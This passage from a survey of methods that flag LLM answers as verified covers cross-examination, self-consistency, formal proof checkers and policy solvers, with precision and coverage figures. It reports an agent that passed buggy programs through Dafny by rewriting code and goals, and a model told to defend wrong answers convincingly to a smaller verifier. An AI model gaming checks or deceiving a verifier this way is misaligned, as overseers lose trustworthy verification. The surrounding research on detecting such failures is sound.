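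The gain on GPQA is large, but voting achieved a similar one with about as many output tokens. Theoria wrote about 44,800 tokens per question, and eight answers from the solver took about 42,400, at 5,300 each. Accepting an answer only when all eight agreed gave 82.9% precision at 35% coverage, compared with 87.6% precision for Theoria. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval of −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be more precise.

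That comparison leaves out input tokens, about 71,600 per question for Theoria and 800 for each solver sample. Counting both input and output, Theoria's budget allows 19 samples. With 30 samples, which is about 1.6 times that budget, unanimous agreement among the samples that gave an answer had 92.7% precision at 41% coverage.

Most of the wrong answers that Theoria verified in these GPQA runs relied on convention lifts, which are added assumptions. Of the 105 verified answers, 54 needed no added assumptions, and 52 of those were right (96.3%). The other 51 relied on at least one, and 40 of those were right (78.4%). A stricter flag could accept only answers that needed no added assumptions, but coverage would fall from 35% to 18%. This flag might not be as precise on new questions, because the comparison uses groups of 54 and 51 answers to the same 100 questions. Harder questions may also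 need more assumptions, so the assumptions themselves may not have caused the errors.

### Why most declined answers never reached a judge

Gupta and colleagues also traced where answers failed in a diagnostic run of 100 questions, with Qwen3-14B in every role. Software errors stopped 12 attempts. Of the 88 that finished, 52 never reached a judge because the formalizer didn't produce a valid proof, and another 15 because it rejected the solver's reasoning. Only the remaining 21 reached a judge.

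Many of the invalid proofs had a simple formatting error. In 117 of 277 proof attempts, the formalizer put a fact's label where the answer should have been. A better formalizer helps with such failures. With the same retry limits, replacing Qwen3-14B with gpt-oss-20b only as the formalizer raised coverage from 14.5% to 30.0%, although the solver's answers also differed between the runs.

Software failures remained common even in the best-performing setup. In 300 attempts at GPQA questions, Theoria verified 105 answers, declined 83 and hit an execution error in the other 112. Gupta and colleagues recommend separately recording rejections by a judge, failures to construct a proof and execution errors. A developer could then tell whether to improve the software or the judges.

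With the stronger models in the original study, Theoria also declined to verify many correct answers. It declined 31 of the 65 GPQA answers, 26 of which were correct. It verified all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to the difficulty of writing multi-stage chemical synthesis as a series of checkable steps. Coverage therefore depends partly on how well a subject fits the format, and Theoria may decline an answer more because of its subject than because of any error.

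### Right answers with faulty arguments

A proof can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, so an answer key can't show whether the steps Theoria records are sound. Gupta and colleagues had outside models audit the 105 verified GPQA proofs without the answer key. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 71 (67.6%), although 92 of the answers matched the key. It found unsupported steps in 20 proofs and incorrect steps in 14. Claude Opus audited only 57 of the proofs. Different ways of combining the two models' verdicts give acceptance rates between 61.0% and 67.6% for all 105.

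GPT-5.6 Terra rejected 25 proofs with right answers and nine with wrong answers. Using it as an additional filter would have raised precision from 87.6% to 94.4% and lowered coverage from 35% to 24%.

Some of its rejections may be mistaken, because the auditors saw only the last entry of each state and no human experts checked their verdicts. The verdicts also depend on which model does the auditing. Open-weight models accepted between 89% and 94% of the same proofs, but they agreed on which ones to reject only about as often as expected by chance.

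Human graders have also found correct answers with invalid arguments in mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), they checked the proofs behind correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar accuracy on final answers but differed widely in how often their proofs were valid. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's result by only about 8%. Human authors make such mistakes too. Among the exam questions that *HLE-Verified* classed as problematic, about half the reference answers were valid, but invalid explanations outnumbered valid ones.

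Language models often miss faulty steps. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions to recent competition problems. The weaker models they tested as verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The scores of Qwen3-14B, which Gupta and colleagues used as a judge, imply that it accepted about 94% of correct steps and caught only about 37% of incorrect ones. GPT-5 did much better, with an average accuracy of 86.5% over correct and incorrect steps. Theoria's judges use different prompts and a more explicit format, so their error rates may differ.

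Models also struggle to grade whole proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, with errors they had inserted. None of the models agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

Checking every step can make a model less accurate at grading proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared three grading prompts on proofs of competition problems. The prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) fell by 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model looking at one step may miss a later part of the proof that fills an apparent gap. They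 also combined different kinds of checks, running a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9 points.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) shows the same tension between rejecting flawed proofs and accepting valid ones. The study is small, covering 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. Like Theoria, Sun's method requires a model to write out what each step assumes and which outside results it uses.

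| Method | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with explicit assumptions | 8 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 18 of 21 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 of 11 | 1 of 10 | 18 of 21 |

Stating the assumptions removed the one false acceptance but led to one more false rejection. One proof was wrongly rejected because experts leave a certain condition unstated, a kind of problem that Theoria's convention lift is meant to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt that asked for flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had learned from online discussions of these problems, so the result may not carry over to new proofs.

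The best evidence for step checking comes from finding errors in proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A language model then checks each module separately. They tested the method with GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a model that read the whole proof. Of the objections they raised, 77% and 76% respectively matched an error the referees had found.

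The rewriting itself seems to matter. On a separate set of competition problems, Barkallah and colleagues found that checking the original steps one by one worked less well than the full method. The rewritten version puts the exact statement of an earlier result next to the step that uses it, which makes it easier to see when the step claims more than that result supports.

A verifier that is better at judging arguments may not be better at selecting correct answers. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) trained proof verifiers with reinforcement learning. The verifiers became better at judging proofs, but the precision of the final answers they selected did not improve.

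## Does cross-examination by a second model make the flag reliable?

A verifier that can ask questions may learn more than one that only reads an argument. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from the courtroom in *LM vs LM*. One model made a factual claim, and a second model questioned it, looking for contradictions with other things the first model said. This detected errors better than earlier methods did on four benchmarks.

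Sedoc and colleagues turned cross-examination into a yes/no flag with a method they call *prover-verifier deliberation*. The *prover* is the model that answers a multiple-choice question and defends its answer. The verifier is usually a smaller model. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims and a short explanation.
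2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges it. A challenge is a question about the one sub-claim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim. It may also change its answer.
4. The verifier judges again. If it has not accepted by its twelfth turn, the attempt counts as a rejection.
5. The flag is "yes" only if the verifier accepted and the prover never changed its answer.

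On a question about designing a test kit for a retrovirus, the prover chose the option that begins by sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's genetic material. One of the prover's sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover conceded this but replied that copying is the standard method for diagnostic kits, and the verifier accepted. The flag was "yes" even though the prover had weakened a sub-claim, because only a change of answer counts as a revision.

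The system can also retry after a failed attempt, giving the prover a summary of what went wrong. The no-revision rule applies only within each attempt, so a retry can start from a different answer and still get a "yes". If every attempt fails, the system returns the most common final answer, unverified.

### What an interactive proof guarantees

The method copies the structure of *interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability.

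Suppose the prover claims that the product of two large matrices, **A** and **B**, is **C**. The verifier picks a random list **t** of zeros and ones and checks whether **A**(**Bt**) = **Ct**, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices. If **C** is wrong, at least half of all such lists expose the error, so a wrong **C** passes ten independent checks with a probability of at most 1/1,024.

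These guarantees don't transfer to two language models, as Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows the chance that a wrong answer survives a model's question, and the verifier can misjudge the reply. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, works out what a guarantee would need when the verifier is a fallible person. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the verifier carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

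1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 1/2 and *c* = 0.9, this is 55% per check, and six passed checks bring it below 3%. But a verifier that makes mistakes can also fail a true claim. Even if the prover answers perfectly, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing all six checks.

The bound *q* has to come from the task. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, a verifier can check one requirement at random each round, so a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing each round if the verifier makes no mistakes. With *c* = 0.9, the schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks to hold false acceptance to 5%. A science question has no such list, so the verifier model asks about whatever looks weakest, and *q* is unknown.

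Asking the same verifier more questions also helps less than it would if its errors were independent. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a system that accepts an answer only after it passes several checks. Suppose half of the answers are right, right answers always pass, and wrong ones pass a single check 30% of the time on average. Five independent checks would give 99.8% precision. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, five checks give 95.3% and ten give 98.2%, because the wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones this verifier is worst at catching. If a tenth of the wrong answers always pass, precision can't exceed 91%, however many checks the system makes.

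*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) provides formal guarantees with a single prover, but for a different kind of task. According to Zhang and colleagues, the task must be a computation that occasionally requires a judgment from a person, and those judgments define what is correct.

### Results on graduate-level science questions

Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. They compared it with eight-sample self-consistency, which verified an answer when all eight samples agreed. They also tested a debate in which three copies of a model revised their answers after seeing one another's. The debate verified an answer when all three copies agreed at the end.

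| Answering model | Check | Calls per question | Coverage | Precision | Unverified answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Self-consistency | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three-way debate | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 33.3% |
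| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | about 3 | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 4 | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | about 29 | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |

Under the standard prompt, Haiku could accept an answer without asking anything. Requiring at least one challenge raised precision from 84.2% to 89.9% and lowered coverage from 77% to 65%. Self-consistency did better than cross-examination with a required challenge on both measures. It verified 130 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while cross-examination verified 116 right and 13 wrong, but it needed eight calls instead of about six.

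Much of self-consistency's advantage came from better answers. Its majority votes were right on 83.3% of all questions, compared with 79.8% for the forced-challenge version's answers. Passing either check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.2. Sedoc and colleagues describe deliberation as comparable to self-consistency at a fraction of the cost. The three-call version is cheaper, but it verified 24 wrong answers, twice as many as self-consistency.

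GPT-5.4 paired with its mini version had the highest precision. The pair verified 85 answers, and 83 of them were right. In chemistry, it verified only 15 of 93 answers. All 15 were right, but so were 42 of the chemistry answers it left unverified.

Results for the same pair of models varied widely between sets of runs. Sonnet and Haiku reached 84.2% precision at 77% coverage in the main results, but 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage in another set listed in the paper's appendix. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If coverage shifts like this, a developer can't restore the intended level by moving a threshold, because this flag doesn't have one.

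In the appendix runs, allowing retries raised coverage to 79.8% but lowered precision to 88.6%. A "self-play" version, apparently with Sonnet in both roles, reached 94.4% precision at 63.1% coverage, so the second model may not need to be different from the first. The roles may still need separate calls, because when Sonnet played both within a single response, it always accepted its own argument unless the prompt required a challenge.

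None of the comparisons had a second model judge each answer once, without a dialogue. A single judgment of that kind did as well as Theoria's step-by-step check, so it isn't clear how much the questioning contributes. Questioning did little to correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that with questioning, the number of right answers went from 151 to 147 for Sonnet in the appendix run, from 153 to 154 for GPT-5.4 and from 190 to 187 for Gemini.

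GPQA Diamond is now too easy a test to distinguish good flags from bad ones. In September 2026, the best models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard answered about 95% of the questions correctly without any flag. That leaves about ten errors in 198 questions for a verifier to find.

### Why precision needs a comparison

Gemini with Flash-Lite had almost the same precision as GPT-5.4 with its mini version, but its flag was much less informative. Of Gemini's verified answers, 97.3% were right, but so were 90.7% of its unverified ones. Sedoc and colleagues call the difference between these two figures the *gap*. It was 6.6 percentage points for Gemini with Flash-Lite and 34.8 for the GPT pair.

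Gemini's final answers were right 94.4% of the time, so 112 answers picked at random would have included about six errors. The 112 that Flash-Lite verified included three. To avoid about three errors, the system left 78 right answers unverified. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between verified and unverified answers runs from −0.1 to 13.7 points. Because that interval includes zero, the flag may have had no value.

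GPT-5.5-pro was a better verifier for Gemini, with the same precision, higher coverage and a gap of 17.3 points. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the improvement to its persistent questioning. But this configuration also allowed up to six attempts, so the verifier may not explain all of the improvement.

A large gap doesn't guarantee a useful flag either. If φ is coverage, then

precision − overall accuracy = (1 − φ) × gap

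The three-way debate had the largest gap in the table, 52.4 points, but it left only nine answers unverified, three of which were right. Because the unverified share, 1 − φ, was only about 4.5%, the flag raised precision just 2.4 points above the accuracy of all the answers. The GPT pair gained about 20 points, with a smaller gap but much lower coverage.

### Combining cross-examination with self-consistency

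Cross-examination and self-consistency made partly different errors. Sedoc and colleagues compared the forced-challenge version with self-consistency on the same 198 questions:

| Which checks said "yes" | Questions | Self-consistency's answers right | Deliberation's answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 107 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Self-consistency only | 35 | 77.1% | 62.9% |
| Deliberation only | 22 | 72.7% | 59.1% |
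| Neither | 34 | 55.9% | 58.8% |

Requiring both checks gave 96.3% precision at 54% coverage. Among the answers that passed self-consistency, where all eight samples agreed, the second check removed 8 of the 12 wrong ones and 27 of the 130 right ones. It therefore rejected wrong answers at about three times the rate of right ones.

Four of the 107 answers that passed both checks were wrong, which gives a 95% interval for precision of about 91% to 99%. The combination takes about 14 calls, and the paper doesn't test whether 14 samples would do as well. Extended thinking may be a better use of the computation. In the appendix, self-consistency with extended thinking had 96.3% precision on its own, at 81.3% coverage.

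### When the verifier knows too little

With a weak verifier, answers flagged as verified were right less often than unverified ones on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Sedoc and colleagues used 513 multiple-choice questions from the exam. Sonnet and Haiku verified 158 answers, of which 24 (15.2%) were right. Of the 355 unverified answers, 79 (22.3%) were right. The strongest pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified 52% of its answers. Of these, 59.0% were right, compared with 31.0% of its unverified answers, so the flag was informative but far from reliable.

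Zhang and colleagues later counted how many right and wrong first answers each pair accepted unchanged. The last column gives the factor by which a "yes" multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 12 |
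| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 0.8 |

Sonnet and Haiku appear twice. Haiku multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.5 on GPQA Diamond but lowered them on the harder exam. Low starting accuracy also limits precision. GPT-5.5's first answers on the exam were right only 42% of the time, so even multiplying the odds by 12 would have raised precision to only about 90%.

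Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. If so, it would accept more answers on the questions it knew least about, which Sonnet was also most likely to get wrong. The follow-up calls this only one possible explanation. The 95% interval for the gap of −7.1 points runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so Haiku's verdicts may simply have been uninformative. Even with the strongest pair, verified answers in engineering were right less often than unverified ones (5 of 16 against 5 of 9), but those samples are too small to show much.

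A more capable verifier doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem solvers were steadily better verifiers only on problems of medium difficulty. When the answering model was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes improved results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. The verifier's similarity to the solver also matters. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when they assigned its text a higher likelihood, after adjusting for how predictable that solver's text was in general.

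An inverted flag also defeats the usual plan of sending doubtful answers to a stronger verifier. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that if a cheap verifier's scores are calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to an expensive verifier. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the 134 wrong answers that Haiku accepted would not have reached the expensive verifier.

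### Can a user detect the failure without an answer key?

The gap is the accuracy of the verified answers minus the accuracy of the unverified ones, so computing it requires an answer key. Sedoc and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that its collapse on Humanity's Last Exam is a "ground-truth-free signal" that the verifier has reached its limit. They write in their own follow-up that computing the gap "requires correctness labels".

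A user without an answer key can see how many answers the verifier accepted and how long it questioned the prover, but could not have detected the failures from either figure. Sonnet accepted 67% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and 41.4% of those were right, while GPT-5.4's mini version accepted only 43% of GPT-5.4's answers on GPQA Diamond, and 97.6% of those were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite averaged a similar number of rounds of questioning on GPQA Diamond (1.7 and 1.9), but their gaps were 32.0 and 6.6 points. The follow-up omits a gap for the Opus pair because its records don't show which answers changed.

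A developer therefore has to grade a sample of answers, and the sample may need to be large, because 513 questions were not enough to tell whether Haiku's flag was inverted or just uninformative.

A verifier can also be tested on deliberately wrong answers, but this may overstate its reliability. Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 false defences (6.1%). When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted 14.9% of 47 honest errors by Sonnet. That sample is small, but a higher rate for honest errors is plausible. Most of the deliberate errors were on questions that Sonnet could answer correctly, and Haiku was probably more likely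 to know the answers to those too.

### A cheaper way to use a second model

A second model can help detect errors without asking any questions. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have it read the first model's answer once, without writing anything, and compute the answer's *perplexity*, which is the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood of its tokens. High perplexity suggests an error. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high.

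On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be much more capable than the first to give this advantage, which suggests a different model of similar size can be enough. On TriviaQA, the answering model's own perplexity was sometimes the better signal. On school mathematics problems, the second model's perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.70 in the selected pairs. Gorbett and Jana ranked answers better by having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers, but this took 10 to 100 times as much computation. Their signal can be computed without an answer key, but a developer who wants a flag with a known precision still needs one to choose the threshold.

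## What changes when the check is a proof, a program or a source document?

Every verifier discussed so far has been a language model or a score computed from one, so it can repeat the mistakes in the answer it checks. A computer program can check some answers without relying on a model's judgment. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, for example, but a short program can check a finished grid. It confirms that the grid keeps the given digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit once, so it rejects every wrong grid.

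Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend such checks wherever designers can write down the rules, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. They contrast two Sudoku systems. SATNet, which learns the rules from examples, solved 98.3% of the puzzles in its original test but only 3.2% of a set with fewer given digits. NeurASP uses a neural network only to read the digits from a picture and leaves the puzzle to a logic solver, so its solutions always obeyed the rules. But if the network misreads a digit, the solver can return a valid solution to a different puzzle from the one in the picture.

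Questions in ordinary language carry the same risk, because a model or a person has to translate them before a formal checker can work on them. If the translation is faithful and the checker has no bugs, a wrong answer can't pass. The false acceptance rate β is therefore

β = P(unfaithful translation | wrong answer) × P(pass | wrong answer, unfaithful translation)

If the translation is unfaithful for 5% of wrong answers, and 40% of those pass, β is 2%, no better than the strict verifier in the earlier examples.

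### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, that also confirmed the proof.

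People can trust this result without reading all 17 million lines. The hypothesis itself is short: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. A mathematician can compare the Lean version, and the definitions it uses, with a textbook. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this comparison as the only check that remains once Lean accepts a proof. The system in that paper used one agent to write a proof in ordinary language and another to translate it into Lean and fill the gaps. It solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014.

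Proofs in ordinary language still need expert readers. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes, checks and revises such proofs without a formal checker. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Luong and colleagues (2026) report that human experts gave it 95.1% on the advanced version of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a harder test, in which mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. A majority of assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of them. Both scores cover a whole set of problems, so neither measures the precision of the answers Aletheia chose to return. By contrast with these ordinary-language proofs, OpenAI's results on ten open problems, released in August 2026, all came with formal proofs in Lean.

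Unlike famous conjectures, most questions don't already have precise statements. *LeanSide* (2026), which checks students' ordinary-language proofs in Lean, calls a translation *faithful* if it preserves what the student wrote and a verdict *accurate* if it matches an expert's judgment of the student's work. If the translator corrects a student's mistake, Lean can accept a valid proof that the student never wrote. Experts found at least one wrong step in 57 of the 137 student proofs they reviewed, so there were many mistakes a translator could have corrected.

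Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because the reference translations may be unreliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates written requirements into a logic for sequences of events, found ambiguities and inconsistencies in the existing benchmarks and removed 48% of the data.

### How an agent "proved" buggy programs correct

A language model that writes both the formal statement and its proof can succeed by changing the statement. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested this on 206 short Python programs, half correct and half buggy, each with a condition that its output should satisfy. An AI agent translated the programs into Dafny, a language whose checker accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification.

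With no restrictions, the agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones, so its precision was 50% and its proofs gave no information about whether a program was correct. The proofs were valid, but they proved the wrong things. In 57% of the unsound cases, the agent rewrote the code. In 35% it restated the goal using library functions it had invented, and in 8% it assumed something it needed.

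Lahiri repaired this by hiding the goal until the translation was finished:

1. The model describes the library functions that the program uses, and the inputs that the documentation allows, before it sees the condition to prove.
2. It translates the program, labelling every line as either copied from the source or added. It receives feedback on syntax and types but not on whether a proof would succeed.
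3. The system freezes the translation, the allowed inputs and the goal. The model may then add only proof steps, and software confirms after each round that the frozen parts haven't changed.

The table shows how many programs each method passed as correct. In the last method, a language model read the program and the condition and judged whether the program was correct, without a proof.

| Method | Correct programs passed | Buggy programs passed | Precision |
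|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | 101 of 103 | 101 of 103 | 50% |
| Staged proof, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 of 103 | 5 of 103 | 94% |
| Staged proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 of 103 | 12 of 103 | 77% |
| Staged proof, GPT-5 mini | 56 of 103 | 38 of 103 | 60% |
| Opinion without a proof | 47 of 103 | 2 of 103 | 96% |

Staging worked well only with the strongest model. GPT-5 mini followed the same stages and still proved 38 buggy programs correct.

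Lahiri's full system also tries to prove programs wrong by finding an input that breaks the condition. It reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs (62%), and 118 of those verdicts (92%) were right. Lahiri compares this 92% with 72% for the model that only gave an opinion, but most of that model's errors were rejections of correct programs. When the model accepted a program, it was about as likely to be right as a proof was. The staged proofs accepted more of the correct programs (70%, against 46% for the model's opinion) and left a record that others could inspect.

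Most of the remaining errors came from deciding which inputs a program had to handle. Three of the five buggy programs passed because the translation excluded inputs that the documentation allowed. In two of these, the translation assumed a list of whole numbers, and the bug appeared only with fractions. All six correct programs that the system "proved" wrong did break the condition, but on inputs that the documentation had failed to exclude, such as two strings of different lengths.

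A fourth buggy program was supposed to return the largest number in a list but added 1 to it. When the model wrote its definition of "maximum", it copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, so the program matched its specification. The fifth case was probably a mistake in the benchmark, since that program failed only on negative numbers, which the documentation ruled out.

### Checking answers against written rules

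Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tests chatbot answers against a company's policies, such as an airline's refund rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and the results below come from a later version of that paper by An, Bayless and colleagues. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. Three models independently translate each question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the three translations agree, a logic solver checks whether the conclusion must follow from the rules and premises. If it does, the system flags the answer as verified.

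The solver can find possibilities that a model overlooks. In one example, a chatbot tells a senior citizen that $35.40 isn't enough to enter a park. The solver found that it is enough, because the policy lets visitors pay partly with credits they can buy at a discount, which brings the cost down to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both classified the chatbot's answer as valid. It looks right because the ordinary senior ticket costs $35.75 with tax.

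Amazon's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%, which is not the same as precision. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report recall beside it. They tested the service and its rivals on 563 question-and-answer pairs about public documents, three times each:

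| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 20.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 23.4% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 4.5% |

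Even at 99.4% soundness, about one approval in 18 was wrong. Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 right ones. The service's precision was only two points above that of three language-model judges, a difference that could be due to chance, and its recall was less than half as high. An and colleagues also made most of the invalid answers artificially, by removing conditions from correct answers or contradicting them, so real chatbot errors may be harder or easier to catch.

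These tests used policies that no expert had corrected. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of correction by experts raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong ones from two to none. With only 20 approvals, the 95% interval for precision runs from 84% to 100%, and the experts had used some of the test questions while making corrections. Some of the problems they fixed were ambiguities in the policy itself, which no solver can resolve. For instance, the policy offered refunds for delays of five hours or more without saying whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one.

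### Testing the translation with examples

A system can also test its translation on simple cases. Raza and Milic-Frayling do this for logic puzzles in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), and return each answer with a yes/no value called "isVerified". In one puzzle, two technicians, Stacy and Yolanda, never repair the same type of machine. A language model translates this rule into code for Z3, a logic solver. It also writes one example that should be allowed (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that shouldn't (both repair televisions). If the code requires only that *some* type of machine isn't shared, the solver finds that the second example is allowed, and the check fails.

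With GPT-4, this method verified answers to 50 of 230 questions from law school admission tests (21.7% coverage), and 47 of the 50 matched the answer key. Across five sets of logic questions, it verified 1,013 of 1,834 answers (55% coverage), and 1,003 of them matched (99% precision). Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute the ten mismatches to errors in the answer keys. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the method verified only 121 answers, and five of them were wrong even after corrections to the keys.

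Those five errors show how a bad translation can pass. In one case, the model merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into a single fact, and neither of its examples tested the difference. In another, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the code and the example, so the two agreed. Other errors came from constraints the model added with no basis in the question.

*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of the solver and the language model for optimisation problems, such as finding the most profitable schedule for buying, storing and selling timber. The solver writes the test cases and the model judges them, because reliable test cases for such problems are hard for a language model to write.

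For each constraint in the translated problem, the solver finds values that satisfy it, values exactly at its limit and values that break it. The language model then judges from the original description whether each value should be allowed. In the timber example, a faulty translation limited the stock to 20 units when the real limit was far higher. The solver presented a stock of 21 as forbidden, the model judged it allowable, and the disagreement exposed the error. A second kind of test hides one number in the solver's best solution, and the model must work it out from the rest, which can reveal a faulty profit formula.

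An answer counts as verified only if it passes every test. Abdul Rahman and colleagues report an average precision of 91.5% with GPT-4o and a "coverage" of 34.2%, but they define coverage as the share of correct answers that pass, which is recall. Their percentages allow a reconstruction of the underlying counts for GPT-4o:

| Problem set | Problems | Right | Verified | Verified and right | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
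|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 269 | 237 | 82 | 76 | 92.7% | 32.1% | 30.5% |
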